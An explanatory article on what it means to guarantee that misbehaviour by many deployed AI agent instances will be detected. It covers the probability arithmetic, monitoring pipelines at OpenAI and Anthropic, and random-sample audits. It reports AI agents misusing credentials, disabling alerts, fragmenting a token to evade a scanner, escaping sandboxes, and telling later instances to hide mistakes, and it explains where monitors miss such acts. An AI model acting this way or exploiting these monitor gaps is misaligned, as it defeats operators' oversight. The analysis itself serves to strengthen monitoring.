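# Guarantees that misbehaviour by any of many deployed AI instances will be detected

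## What a fleet is and what a detection guarantee can mean

Companies that build or use AI models usually run many copies of the same model at once, each on its own task. Some of these copies work as agents, which carry out multi-step work on a computer with little human direction. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. No staff could read everything that so many agents do, so operators use automated monitoring. An operator may want to assure customers, regulators or its own board that it will find out if any copy misbehaves. That assurance can mean at least four things, some far harder to deliver than others.

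A software company might give its backlog of bugs to a coding model and start one million runs in a month. In each run, one copy of the model receives a bug report, a working copy of the code, and permission to edit files and run tests. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, with its own task and its own context (the text the model takes as input). The *fleet* is all the instances that the company runs and that its detection guarantee covers. A *transcript* is the record of one instance's inputs, outputs and commands, plus the model's written reasoning if the company keeps it. A *monitor* is a program, often another AI model, that reads transcripts or live activity and flags anything suspicious.

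Suppose that one instance cannot make a test pass because it lacks access to a database. It finds a colleague's password in a configuration file and logs in. The company's rules forbid this, so the login is a *misbehaviour event*, meaning one act by an instance that falls under a written definition of what it must not do. The example is realistic, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the use of other people's credentials among the behaviours found in the company's adversarial audits of its own models.

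The definition of misbehaviour has to be written down because the rest of the calculation counts events that fall under it. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and that many organisations deploy agents without drawing one clearly. Borderline cases are common enough to matter. OpenAI disclosed that one agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications. That act breaks a rule against switching off alerts without authorisation, but probably not a rule against deliberate sabotage. If two companies with identical fleets used different rules, one could honestly report one event and the other none.

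*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scores 9,000 outputs per model, from 90 prompts, under three nested definitions of failure. The first counts only harmful outputs, the second adds outputs in which the model did not refuse, and the third also adds gibberish. Each definition yields its own failure probability p, so the expected number of failures over Q queries, Q × p, depends on the definition used.

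Scale matters because of that multiplication. If a model fails once in 10,000 runs, the software company should expect about 100 forbidden logins in a month of a million runs. A test of 1,000 runs before release would show no failures about nine times in ten. Even if a test of 10,000 runs showed exactly one failure, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 3 to about 560 per million.

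Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to narrow that gap. They note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Their method estimates the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of those probabilities to a larger number of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This is good forecasting, but the operator still has to watch the fleet, because a factor of ten is the difference between ten forbidden logins and a hundred, and the method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones.

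### Four promises in one sentence

"Misbehaviour in any instance will be detected" could commit an operator to any of these:

- The *alarm promise*: if at least one instance misbehaves, an alarm goes off.
- The *every-instance promise*: the operator catches each instance that misbehaves.
- The *rate promise*: misbehaviour occurs in less than a stated share of runs, say one in 100,000.
- The *time promise*: the operator recognises a misbehaviour event within a stated time, or a stated number of tasks, after it happens.

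The alarm promise and the every-instance promise sound almost alike, and a little probability shows how far apart they are. Suppose that k misbehaviour events occur, and that the operator's whole process, human review included, recognises each one with the same *detection probability* d, independently of the others. The process misses any given event with probability 1 − d, and misses all k of them with probability (1 − d)^k. Therefore:

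P(catch at least one) = 1 − (1 − d)^k

P(catch all) = d^k

If k = 100 events occur in a month and each is detected independently with probability d = 0.99, the operator is practically certain to catch at least one, since the chance of missing them all is 10^−200. The chance of catching all 100 is about 37%. On average the operator misses one event a month, even with a process that most people would call excellent.

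| Events (k) | d = 0.99, at least one | d = 0.99, all | d = 0.10, at least one | d = 0.10, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 90% | 65% | practically 0 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 37% | over 99.99% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.004% | over 99.99% | practically 0 |

More misbehaviour makes the alarm promise easier to keep and the every-instance promise harder. A bad detection process can therefore meet the alarm promise if the model misbehaves often enough. With d = 0.10, 29 events give the operator a 95% chance of noticing at least one, but on average it will miss about 26 of the 29.

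The hard case for the alarm promise is a single event. At k = 1 both formulas reduce to d, and a larger fleet does not help, because the other 999,999 instances in the software company's month only add transcripts to search through. Some of the outcomes that people worry about most could start with very few events. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, though not highly robust ones. A near-certain alarm after a hundred events is little comfort against a danger of that sort, so the relevant number is d for one event.

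The every-instance promise requires d, the chance of detecting any one event, to be very close to 1. To have a 95% chance of catching all of 100 events, the operator can miss no more than about one in 2,000; for 1,000 events, no more than about one in 20,000. These figures are too pessimistic for instances that misbehave repeatedly, because recognising one event is enough to expose the instance. If an instance commits m events and detections are independent, the probability of catching it is 1 − (1 − d)^m.

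Real events also differ in how visible they are. Jones and colleagues write the chance that at least one of n queries produces a bad output as 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability for query i and Π means that the terms are multiplied together. Similarly, if d_i is the chance of detecting event i, the chance of catching at least one event is 1 − Π(1 − d_i), and the chance of catching all of them is Π d_i. If any event has d_i = 0, the chance of catching all of them is zero, however good the process is on the rest. If every event has d_i = 0, a thousand events are no more likely to raise the alarm than one. These formulas also assume independence, which is a strong assumption because instances of one model, read by one monitor, may all evade it for the same reason.

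The rate promise is about how often misbehaviour occurs, so an operator can keep it while missing individual events. An operator can also break it while detecting every event. If the software company catches all hundred forbidden logins in its million runs, its failure rate is still one in 10,000. Case reports cannot establish a rate. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reported that when OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour in 2026, it cautioned that they were individual examples and did not measure how often misalignment occurs. One of the cases did come with a frequency. In about 2% of the internal summaries of a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found notes telling later instances to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Such a figure counts only what the search found, so it understates the true rate if the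 search missed some.

A usable promise about detection time states what share of *all* misbehaviour events the operator recognises within, say, an hour. OpenAI has published an encouraging example of fast detection. In September 2026 a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet; the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. One fast detection does not give a time limit for the next event, and neither does the average delay over detected events, because it leaves out the events that nobody ever recognised.

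Detection means someone recognises a misbehaviour event, while prevention means the event never happens or never takes effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes and blocking safeguards, which are meant to prevent misbehaviour, alongside monitoring. A monitor that checks an action before the agent executes it can both detect and prevent misbehaviour, but one that reads transcripts afterwards can only detect it.

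### Coverage, recall, false alarms and base rates

The value of d is the product of three rates. *Coverage* is the share of the fleet's activity that a monitor examines. *Recall* is the share of misbehaviour events in that activity that the monitor flags. The third rate is the share of those flagged events that a human reviewer correctly confirms. With 90% coverage, 95% recall and 98% confirmation, d is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%. If an operator reports 99% recall, d is 0.99 only if coverage and human review are both perfect.

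According to The Indian Express, METR has described ways a monitor that checks each proposed action can fail, and they closely match this chain. An action may fall outside the monitoring criteria (a failure of the written definition), never reach the monitor (coverage), evade detection (recall), or be wrongly cleared by a human reviewer (review).

Multiplying by coverage also assumes that misbehaviour is as common in unexamined activity as in examined activity, which may be false. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in internal cybersecurity evaluations that had no misalignment monitors running. The monitors' d was therefore zero for those events, whatever share of OpenAI's other activity they covered.

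Full coverage, however, does not determine recall. Mint reports that all actions of the Anthropic agents on the platform pass through an online monitor before execution, and that in August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. The block rate does not reveal recall either, because it combines harmful actions stopped correctly with harmless ones stopped by mistake, and does not show how many harmful actions the monitor let through. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes oversight of agents as one of three things that AI companies should measure publicly. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the oversight measures are coverage (how much agent activity the company monitors), delay (how long review takes) and flag rate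 (how often the monitoring flags something). An outsider would still need recall to calculate d from these measures.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags. It generally rises with recall, because a monitor that reacts to fainter signs of misbehaviour also flags more harmless transcripts. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tunes the lightweight classifiers at the first stage of its internal system to catch as many risks as possible, accepting some false alarms, and more expensive reviewers sort the flagged cases at later stages. Any alarm promise needs a stated false-alarm rate, because an alarm that sounded every day would satisfy the promise but give the operator no information.

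How far anyone can trust a flag depends on the *base rate*, meaning how common misbehaviour is in the fleet. Suppose the software company's monitor examines all million transcripts, 100 of which contain one forbidden login each, with 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 99 genuine cases and about 1,000 harmless transcripts, so only one flag in eleven is real. If the model improves until only one transcript in the million contains a forbidden login, the same monitor still produces about 1,000 flags, and at most one of them is real. A single event is therefore the hardest case both for the alarm promise and for the people who read the flags.

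According to Anthropic figures reported by Mint, the company's second, offline monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one flag in 2,000, go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the rate as one to two flags per 1,000 transcripts. If both figures describe the same activity, the monitor reads some 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Sending so few flags to people may be a good use of reviewers' time, provided the automated review ranks the flags well. But if it ranks a real event too low and nobody recognises the event later, that event counts as a miss in d, even though the monitor flagged it.

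## How one act of misbehaviour becomes an alarm

When an instance in the software company's fleet logs in with a colleague's password, the login sets off an alarm only if every step in a sequence succeeds. The company's systems must record the login, a monitor must examine the record and flag it, any later filters must let the flag through, and a person must read the case and recognise a breach of the rules.

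### The chain and its product

Coverage, recall and human confirmation leave out a stage that large operators now depend on: the automated filters that sort flags before any person sees them. With the filters included,

d = c × r × f × h

where c is coverage (here, the share of events that the company records and a monitor examines), r is recall, f is the share of flagged events that the filters keep, and h is the share of those that a person reads and recognises. If the four rates are 90%, 80%, 70% and 90%, then d = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.45. None of the four numbers looks terrible by itself, but the process misses more than half of all events. Out of 100 forbidden logins, 10 never reach a monitor, the monitor overlooks 18, the filters throw out about 22, and the reviewers miss 5.

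The product cannot exceed its lowest factor, so the weakest stage is usually the one to work on. Raising recall from 80% to 95% would bring d to 54%, while the same effort put into the filters, raising them from 70% to 95%, would bring it to 62%.

Each rate is conditional, so the operator has to measure it on the events that the earlier stages passed on. Suppose half of all events are blatant and half are subtle, and the monitor and the reviewers each catch 95% of the blatant ones and 5% of the subtle ones. Each stage then has an average rate of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true combined rate is 45%, because nearly all the events that reach the reviewers are blatant. If the reviewers instead caught 5% of the blatant events and 95% of the subtle ones, the averages would be the same but the combined rate would be under 5%.

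In practice, events have been lost at both the start and the end of this chain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to check this against.

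Losing a transcript is worse than failing to flag it, because an operator can search stored transcripts again later. The same risk report describes eleven months in which traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags. Although this gap affected the detection of misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by instances, it shows why stored transcripts are valuable. Anthropic ran a new classifier over those it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

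At the other end of the chain, a flag can reach a company without anyone recognising what it means. A cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026, the month before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In the formula, those events passed r but failed at h.

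### How OpenAI and Anthropic build the chain

Even a single agent can produce more than a person can check. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it impractical, perhaps impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. Having a large model read everything is expensive, so a common design runs a cheap check first and sends only part of the traffic to a more expensive one. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reported in January 2026 that activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text, cost orders of magnitude less than classifiers built on language models. Those probes are meant to detect users who try to break a model's safeguards, but the saving is the same when the target is a misbehaving agent.

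The system OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 begins with activation probes. Because OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag to the next check, as Diario TI reported. This sample can show OpenAI what the probes miss, but it barely raises detection. If the probes catch 80% of events, the sample picks up 5% of the remaining 20%, for a total of 81%. The company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, go straight to the next check.

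That check is a reviewer model. It reads the agent's recent conversation, tool use and *chain of thought* (the reasoning the agent writes out before acting), with the same context the agent had. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the original agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to test what happened. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI runs two kinds of investigator. One looks for security incidents that need intervention, and the other looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate risk.

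For sensitive workloads, OpenAI adds a final automated stage that compares the transcript with network logs, system telemetry and information from earlier incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. This is probably the most valuable part of the design for catching deception, because an agent writes its own transcript and may omit actions or describe them misleadingly. A network log records a connection whether or not the agent mentions it.

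The alert then has to reach someone. High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only where paging is on. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from running alerts around the clock everywhere. Only alerts from frontier training page staff at any hour. OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic, and alerts from most other traffic go out only during working hours, so one raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Some critical alerts already pause the affected workload automatically, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

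OpenAI runs a version of the system on some customers' use of its most capable models, but it does not routinely send cases flagged there to its own human reviewers. The system can pause a conversation, and a business customer can have alerts sent to its security team. For those instances, h depends largely on the customer, so a guarantee from OpenAI would depend on people it does not employ.

Anthropic monitors its internal traffic mostly offline, using two monitors that read transcripts after the agent has acted. One runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only what the monitored model wrote. The other runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt. They examine different kinds of traffic, at sampling rates from 100% down to 0.02%. A second stage removes false positives and selects the roughly 50 *trajectories* (the full sequences of actions in a run) that researchers read each week. Diario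 TI (2026), which compares three AI companies, adds that the monitors are weaker than the models they watch and that METR found human review running days behind.

Anthropic also built a real-time classifier after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic concedes that its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

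Anthropic published numbers for the first part of the chain when it searched its archives for further incidents of this kind. A first scan searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search re-identified four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. This is some evidence that the two stages work on incidents of that type, though four is a small number. A search for web addresses would also not find an agent that misused a password on an internal system.

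Neither company has published enough to fill in all four factors. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's description of its system gives no detection rates.

### Too many alarms for the people who read them

When misbehaviour is rare, most flags are false, and a large fleet can produce so many that reviewing them takes a large staff. If ten of a million transcripts a day contain misbehaviour, a monitor with 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags 8 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one alert in 126 is real. At ten minutes each, a day's alerts take 168 hours to review, which requires 21 people working eight hours every day, including weekends.

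If the company has two reviewers, they can read 96 cases a day. If they picked those at random from the pile, they would find fewer than one real event a day on average. Reading the most suspicious cases first makes more sense, and amounts to raising the threshold at which the monitor flags a transcript. But a higher threshold also excludes real events, and how many depends on how well the monitor's suspicion scores separate misbehaving transcripts from harmless ones. The table assumes that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the first row matches the monitor above.

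| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Recall | Real events flagged, of 10 | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80% | 8.0 | 1 in 126 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 58% | 5.8 | 1 in 18 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 37% | 3.7 | 1 in 4 |

Two reviewers can handle roughly the workload in the middle row, where the company misses more than two of the ten events every day. The number of reviewers therefore effectively determines the recall. If a company measured 80% recall in the laboratory and then raised the threshold because its staff could not keep up, it should no longer quote 80%.

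Suppose the company instead leaves the threshold where it was and adds a second automated stage, a filter that keeps 90% of the real events and 5% of the false alerts. The reviewers then get about 57 cases a day, 7 of them real, which is better than the higher threshold on both counts. This explains why OpenAI and Anthropic put so much automated filtering between the monitor and the human reviewer. But if the filter is a similar model looking at the same text, it will tend to discard the same hard cases that the monitor nearly missed. A filter that keeps 90% of easy test cases may therefore keep far fewer of the real ones.

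Human capacity also limits how many events a process can recognise. Manual review at Anthropic sends about 50 trajectories a week to researchers, so it can recognise at most about 50 events a week by that route. This hardly affects the alarm promise, which needs only one recognised event. But in a week with more than about 50 events, the every-instance promise can't be kept by that route unless the researchers respond to a recognised case by searching the archive for similar ones.

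Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to expect them. Anthropic found that people had wrongly dismissed some of its automated monitors' flags as false positives. Those flags concerned flawed training environments, not misbehaving instances, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

Some disputed flags are neither clearly real nor clearly false. Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over about a million tasks by coding agents and reported that most of the flagged events reflected misunderstanding or excess zeal rather than hostile intent. Whether those count as false alarms depends on the written definition of misbehaviour. An agent that misreads its instructions and uses a forbidden password has still used it, so a reviewer who closes the case as an honest mistake removes an event from the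 count.

### Why monitors have to read whole runs

Checking each action separately works for many purposes. For example, a rule can block an agent from deleting a production database, whatever the agent's reason. But separate checks can miss misbehaviour made up of steps that each look harmless.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident during internal use of a model that works for very long periods. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and tried to obtain them. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them while its program was running, so that the complete token never appeared in one place. A check on either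 fragment would have found a meaningless string. Anyone reading the whole transcript would easily have noticed the evasion, because the model wrote in both its comments and its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner.

In another case the missing context was the user's instruction. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public project it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then followed the project's instructions. Coding agents routinely submit work to GitHub, so the submission was misbehaviour only because of OpenAI's instruction. A monitor that reads only the model's output, as one of Anthropic's does, would not have access to such an instruction unless the model mentioned it.

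Checking each action separately also makes false alarms more likely over a whole run. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless action with probability a, independently of the others, a harmless run of n actions has probability 1 − (1 − a)^n of being flagged at least once. For a = 0.1% and n = 500, that is 39%. To keep false alarms down to 0.1% of such runs, the monitor could flag only about one harmless action in 500,000. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the operator states whether it is per action or per run.

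OpenAI paused the long-running model and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before running, so its low rating seems partly due to luck.

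More context does not always help the monitor. Diario TI reports a METR finding that, in an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. Apparently the model's written justification led the monitor to classify the actions as acceptable. This is one incident, but it suggests that an operator should test a monitor with and without the reasoning before deciding what to show it.

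Sometimes even a whole transcript is too short to reveal misbehaviour. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks only become visible across many requests. According to ai.rud.is, the company has seen people use compromised accounts to attack the accounts' owners, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time. Agreements to keep none of a customer's data limit this kind of search.

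### How long recognition takes

A monitor that waits until the agent has finished can review the whole run, but the agent may run for days. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitor started only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could delay review indefinitely. For frontier training and internal Codex use, OpenAI now checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context. It is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

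Although the rates in the chain multiply, the delays add. The total delay is the time until a monitor examines the transcript, plus the wait for later filters, the time until a person opens the case, and the time that person needs to understand it. A faster monitor helps little if its flags then wait in a queue for a week.

In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training breached its network isolation through DNS queries, the look-ups that translate web addresses into numerical ones. A person was reviewing the breach within about 18 minutes, while the training run was still going, which shows how short the total delay can be. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

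The other case took more than two months to discover. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in the tip form, claiming that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, according to the police statement in Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in the week of 5 October. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and called the two-month delay unacceptable.

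OpenAI was thousands of times faster than Anthropic in these cases, but they are not a fair comparison of the two companies. OpenAI's breach happened in frontier training, the only place where its alerts go out at any hour, and an unexpected internet connection from a sealed environment is a fairly clear signal. The false tip in Anthropic's case was an ordinary form submission by a model that had permission to use websites. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything with destructive consequences, but had not explicitly forbidden submitting forms. A monitor checking the run against those instructions would have had no clear rule to apply. Anthropic says it now has tools that detect and block such behaviour automatically.

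Other incidents at Anthropic also went undetected for months. Anthropic began a transcript review on 23 July and found incidents dating back to April. The review missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which Anthropic noticed only in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained an incident from January. Detection was delayed because no one had examined the existing records.

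A long delay matters most when the behaviour repeats. If instances in a fleet commit the same kind of act ten times a day, an operator that recognises the first one in 18 minutes will usually stop the rest before a second occurs, while an operator that takes 72 days will let about 720 happen first. To promise recognition within a given time, the operator has to multiply d by the share of recognised events that come to light within that time. If d is 45% and half of the recognised events come to light within an hour, the operator recognises about 23% of all events within an hour.

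## Auditing a random sample of the fleet's work

An operator that lacks the resources to examine every transcript can closely examine a random sample. This leaves the other transcripts unchecked, but a small sample lets the operator use a better and more expensive examiner, such as a stronger model or a person. Random selection also lets the operator calculate its chance of missing misbehaviour, provided it knows how good the examiner is.

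### How large the sample has to be

Call a transcript bad if it contains at least one misbehaviour event. Suppose the fleet produces N transcripts, K of them bad, and the operator draws n at random without drawing any of them twice. The first draw is clean with probability (N − K)/N. If it is clean, N − 1 transcripts remain, of which N − K − 1 are clean, so the next draw is clean with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying the n fractions gives the chance that the whole sample is clean, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of drawing at least one bad transcript:

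P(at least one) = 1 − [(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

If the sample is a small part of the fleet's work, removing a few transcripts barely changes the proportions. Every fraction is then close to 1 − p, where p = K/N is the share of transcripts that are bad, and the formula shortens to:

P(at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n

Of the software company's million transcripts for the month, 100 contain a forbidden login. A random sample of 10,000 has a 63.4% chance of including at least one of them by the exact formula, and a 63.2% chance by the short one.

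To find the sample size for a chosen chance of missing everything, set (1 − p)^n equal to that chance and take logarithms:

n = ln(miss probability) / ln(1 − p)

If the failure rate p is one in 10,000, the required sample size n is about 30,000 transcripts for a miss probability of 5% and about 46,000 for 1%. In this formula, n does not depend on the total number of transcripts in the fleet, so a company with ten million transcripts and the same failure rate would need the same sample sizes.

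The short formula becomes inaccurate when very few transcripts are bad, because the sample then has to include a large part of the fleet's work. The table shows how many transcripts out of a million an auditor must sample to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad one.

| Bad transcripts in a million | Short formula | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 29,500 |
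| 10 | 300,000 | 259,000 |
| 1 | 3,000,000 | 950,000 |

In the last row, the short formula gives a sample size three times the number of transcripts that exist. The exact answer is 95% of the fleet's work, because the chance that a random sample includes a single bad transcript equals the share of transcripts sampled. Random audits are therefore a poor way to look for one rare event.

They work much better against common failures. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply the same arithmetic to people. They worry that staff at AI companies no longer understand the research that AI does for them. Their remedy is to have independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who have to answer without AI help. The paper gives the number of audits needed to find at least one failure:

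| Share of research that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest workload, but it is enough only because the audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues assume that auditors choose projects at random and that failures are independent. If auditors draw each project at random from the whole company, clustering of failures hardly matters, because the draws are still independent. It matters a great deal if they take a short cut and audit many projects from one team. If every project fails in 25% of the teams and none fails in the rest, seventeen audits of one randomly chosen team would have a 25% chance of finding a failure, instead of 99%.

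### When the examiner misses things

The formulas above assume that the examiner recognises every bad transcript in the sample. If it recognises each one with probability r, a randomly drawn transcript is both bad and recognised with probability p × r, so p × r replaces p:

P(at least one recognised) ≈ 1 − (1 − p × r)^n

With 80% recall, the software company needs to sample about 37,400 transcripts instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of detection. If flagged transcripts also have to pass the filters and human reviewers of the earlier example, which keep 70% and 90% of real cases, r becomes the combined recall of all three stages. That is about 50%, so the company needs about 59,400 transcripts. If the examiner never recognises a certain kind of misbehaviour, no sample is large enough to detect it.

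An operator can have a mediocre examiner check every transcript or an excellent one check a few. A monitor with 50% recall that checks the fleet's entire output has a 50% chance of catching a single bad transcript, while a person with 95% recall who reads 1% of the output has a chance of less than 1%. If there are 100 bad transcripts and the monitor's misses are independent, the monitor is practically certain to catch at least one, and the person has about a 62% chance. But a random sample may be the operator's only chance of catching misbehaviour that the monitor always misses. This is a good reason to run a small audit alongside the monitor and to include transcripts that the monitor has cleared.

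### How much a clean audit rules out

If a fleet behaves well, most audits find nothing. The operator will want to turn this into a statement about the failure rate, and the usual way is to ask how high the rate could be before a clean sample became a surprise. If "surprise" means a 5% chance, the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so:

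p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or about 1,000 bad transcripts in a fleet with a million. A clean result is good news, but it is still compatible with ten times as many forbidden logins as the software company actually had.

The limit means that if the true rate were 0.1%, an audit of this size would find no bad transcripts only about one time in twenty. It does not mean that 1,000 bad transcripts are likely, or that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the audit finds exactly one bad transcript, the 3 becomes 4.7 at 95% confidence, so one discovery among 3,000 transcripts puts the limit at about 0.16%.

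The limit of 3/n holds only if the examiner catches every bad transcript it reads. If it catches only a fraction r of them (its recall), the limit rises to 3/(n × r). With 80% recall, the 3,000 clean transcripts are compatible with up to about 1,250 bad ones in a million, and with 50% recall, up to about 2,000.

By the same rule, an operator needs about 300,000 clean transcripts to claim that fewer than one in 100,000 is bad. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people. In practice a model has to do most of the reading, so the claim depends on the model's recall.

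For small samples, the rule of three overstates the upper limit on the failure rate. After seventeen comprehension audits with no failures, the full calculation puts the rate below about 16%, and the rule puts it below 18%. A company could still pass all seventeen audits with one project in ten that nobody there understands.

Such a limit covers only transcripts that could have been sampled. If the software company audits September's runs and then gives its instances access to the production database in October, September's clean result is weak evidence about how the instances behave in October.

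### What Anthropic samples

Anthropic disclosed the sampling rates for its two offline monitors in its August 2026 risk report, which describes the company's practice up to mid-July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the passage in shortened form, and ai.rud.is lists the same rates in a table. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it work as an agent, and *extended thinking* is a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

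The last column below gives the number of bad items needed for a 95% chance that the monitor reads at least one. It comes from the formula for the alarm promise, with the sampling rate s in place of d: k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s).

| Traffic | Monitor | Sampling rate | Bad items for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking output from the most common agent scaffolds | Opus 4.6 | 100% | 1 |
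| Impactful tool calls from the most common coding scaffolds | Opus 4.8 | 25% | 11 |
| Extended-thinking output with signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% | 59 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| All traffic | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, not consistently | about 15,000 |

These numbers account only for whether a monitor reads a bad item. According to thezvi, the filters applied after the monitors cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also removed most of the true positives. If a monitor flags 80% of the bad items it reads and the filters keep half of those, the sample needed when 0.2% of items are bad rises from about 1,500 items to about 3,700.

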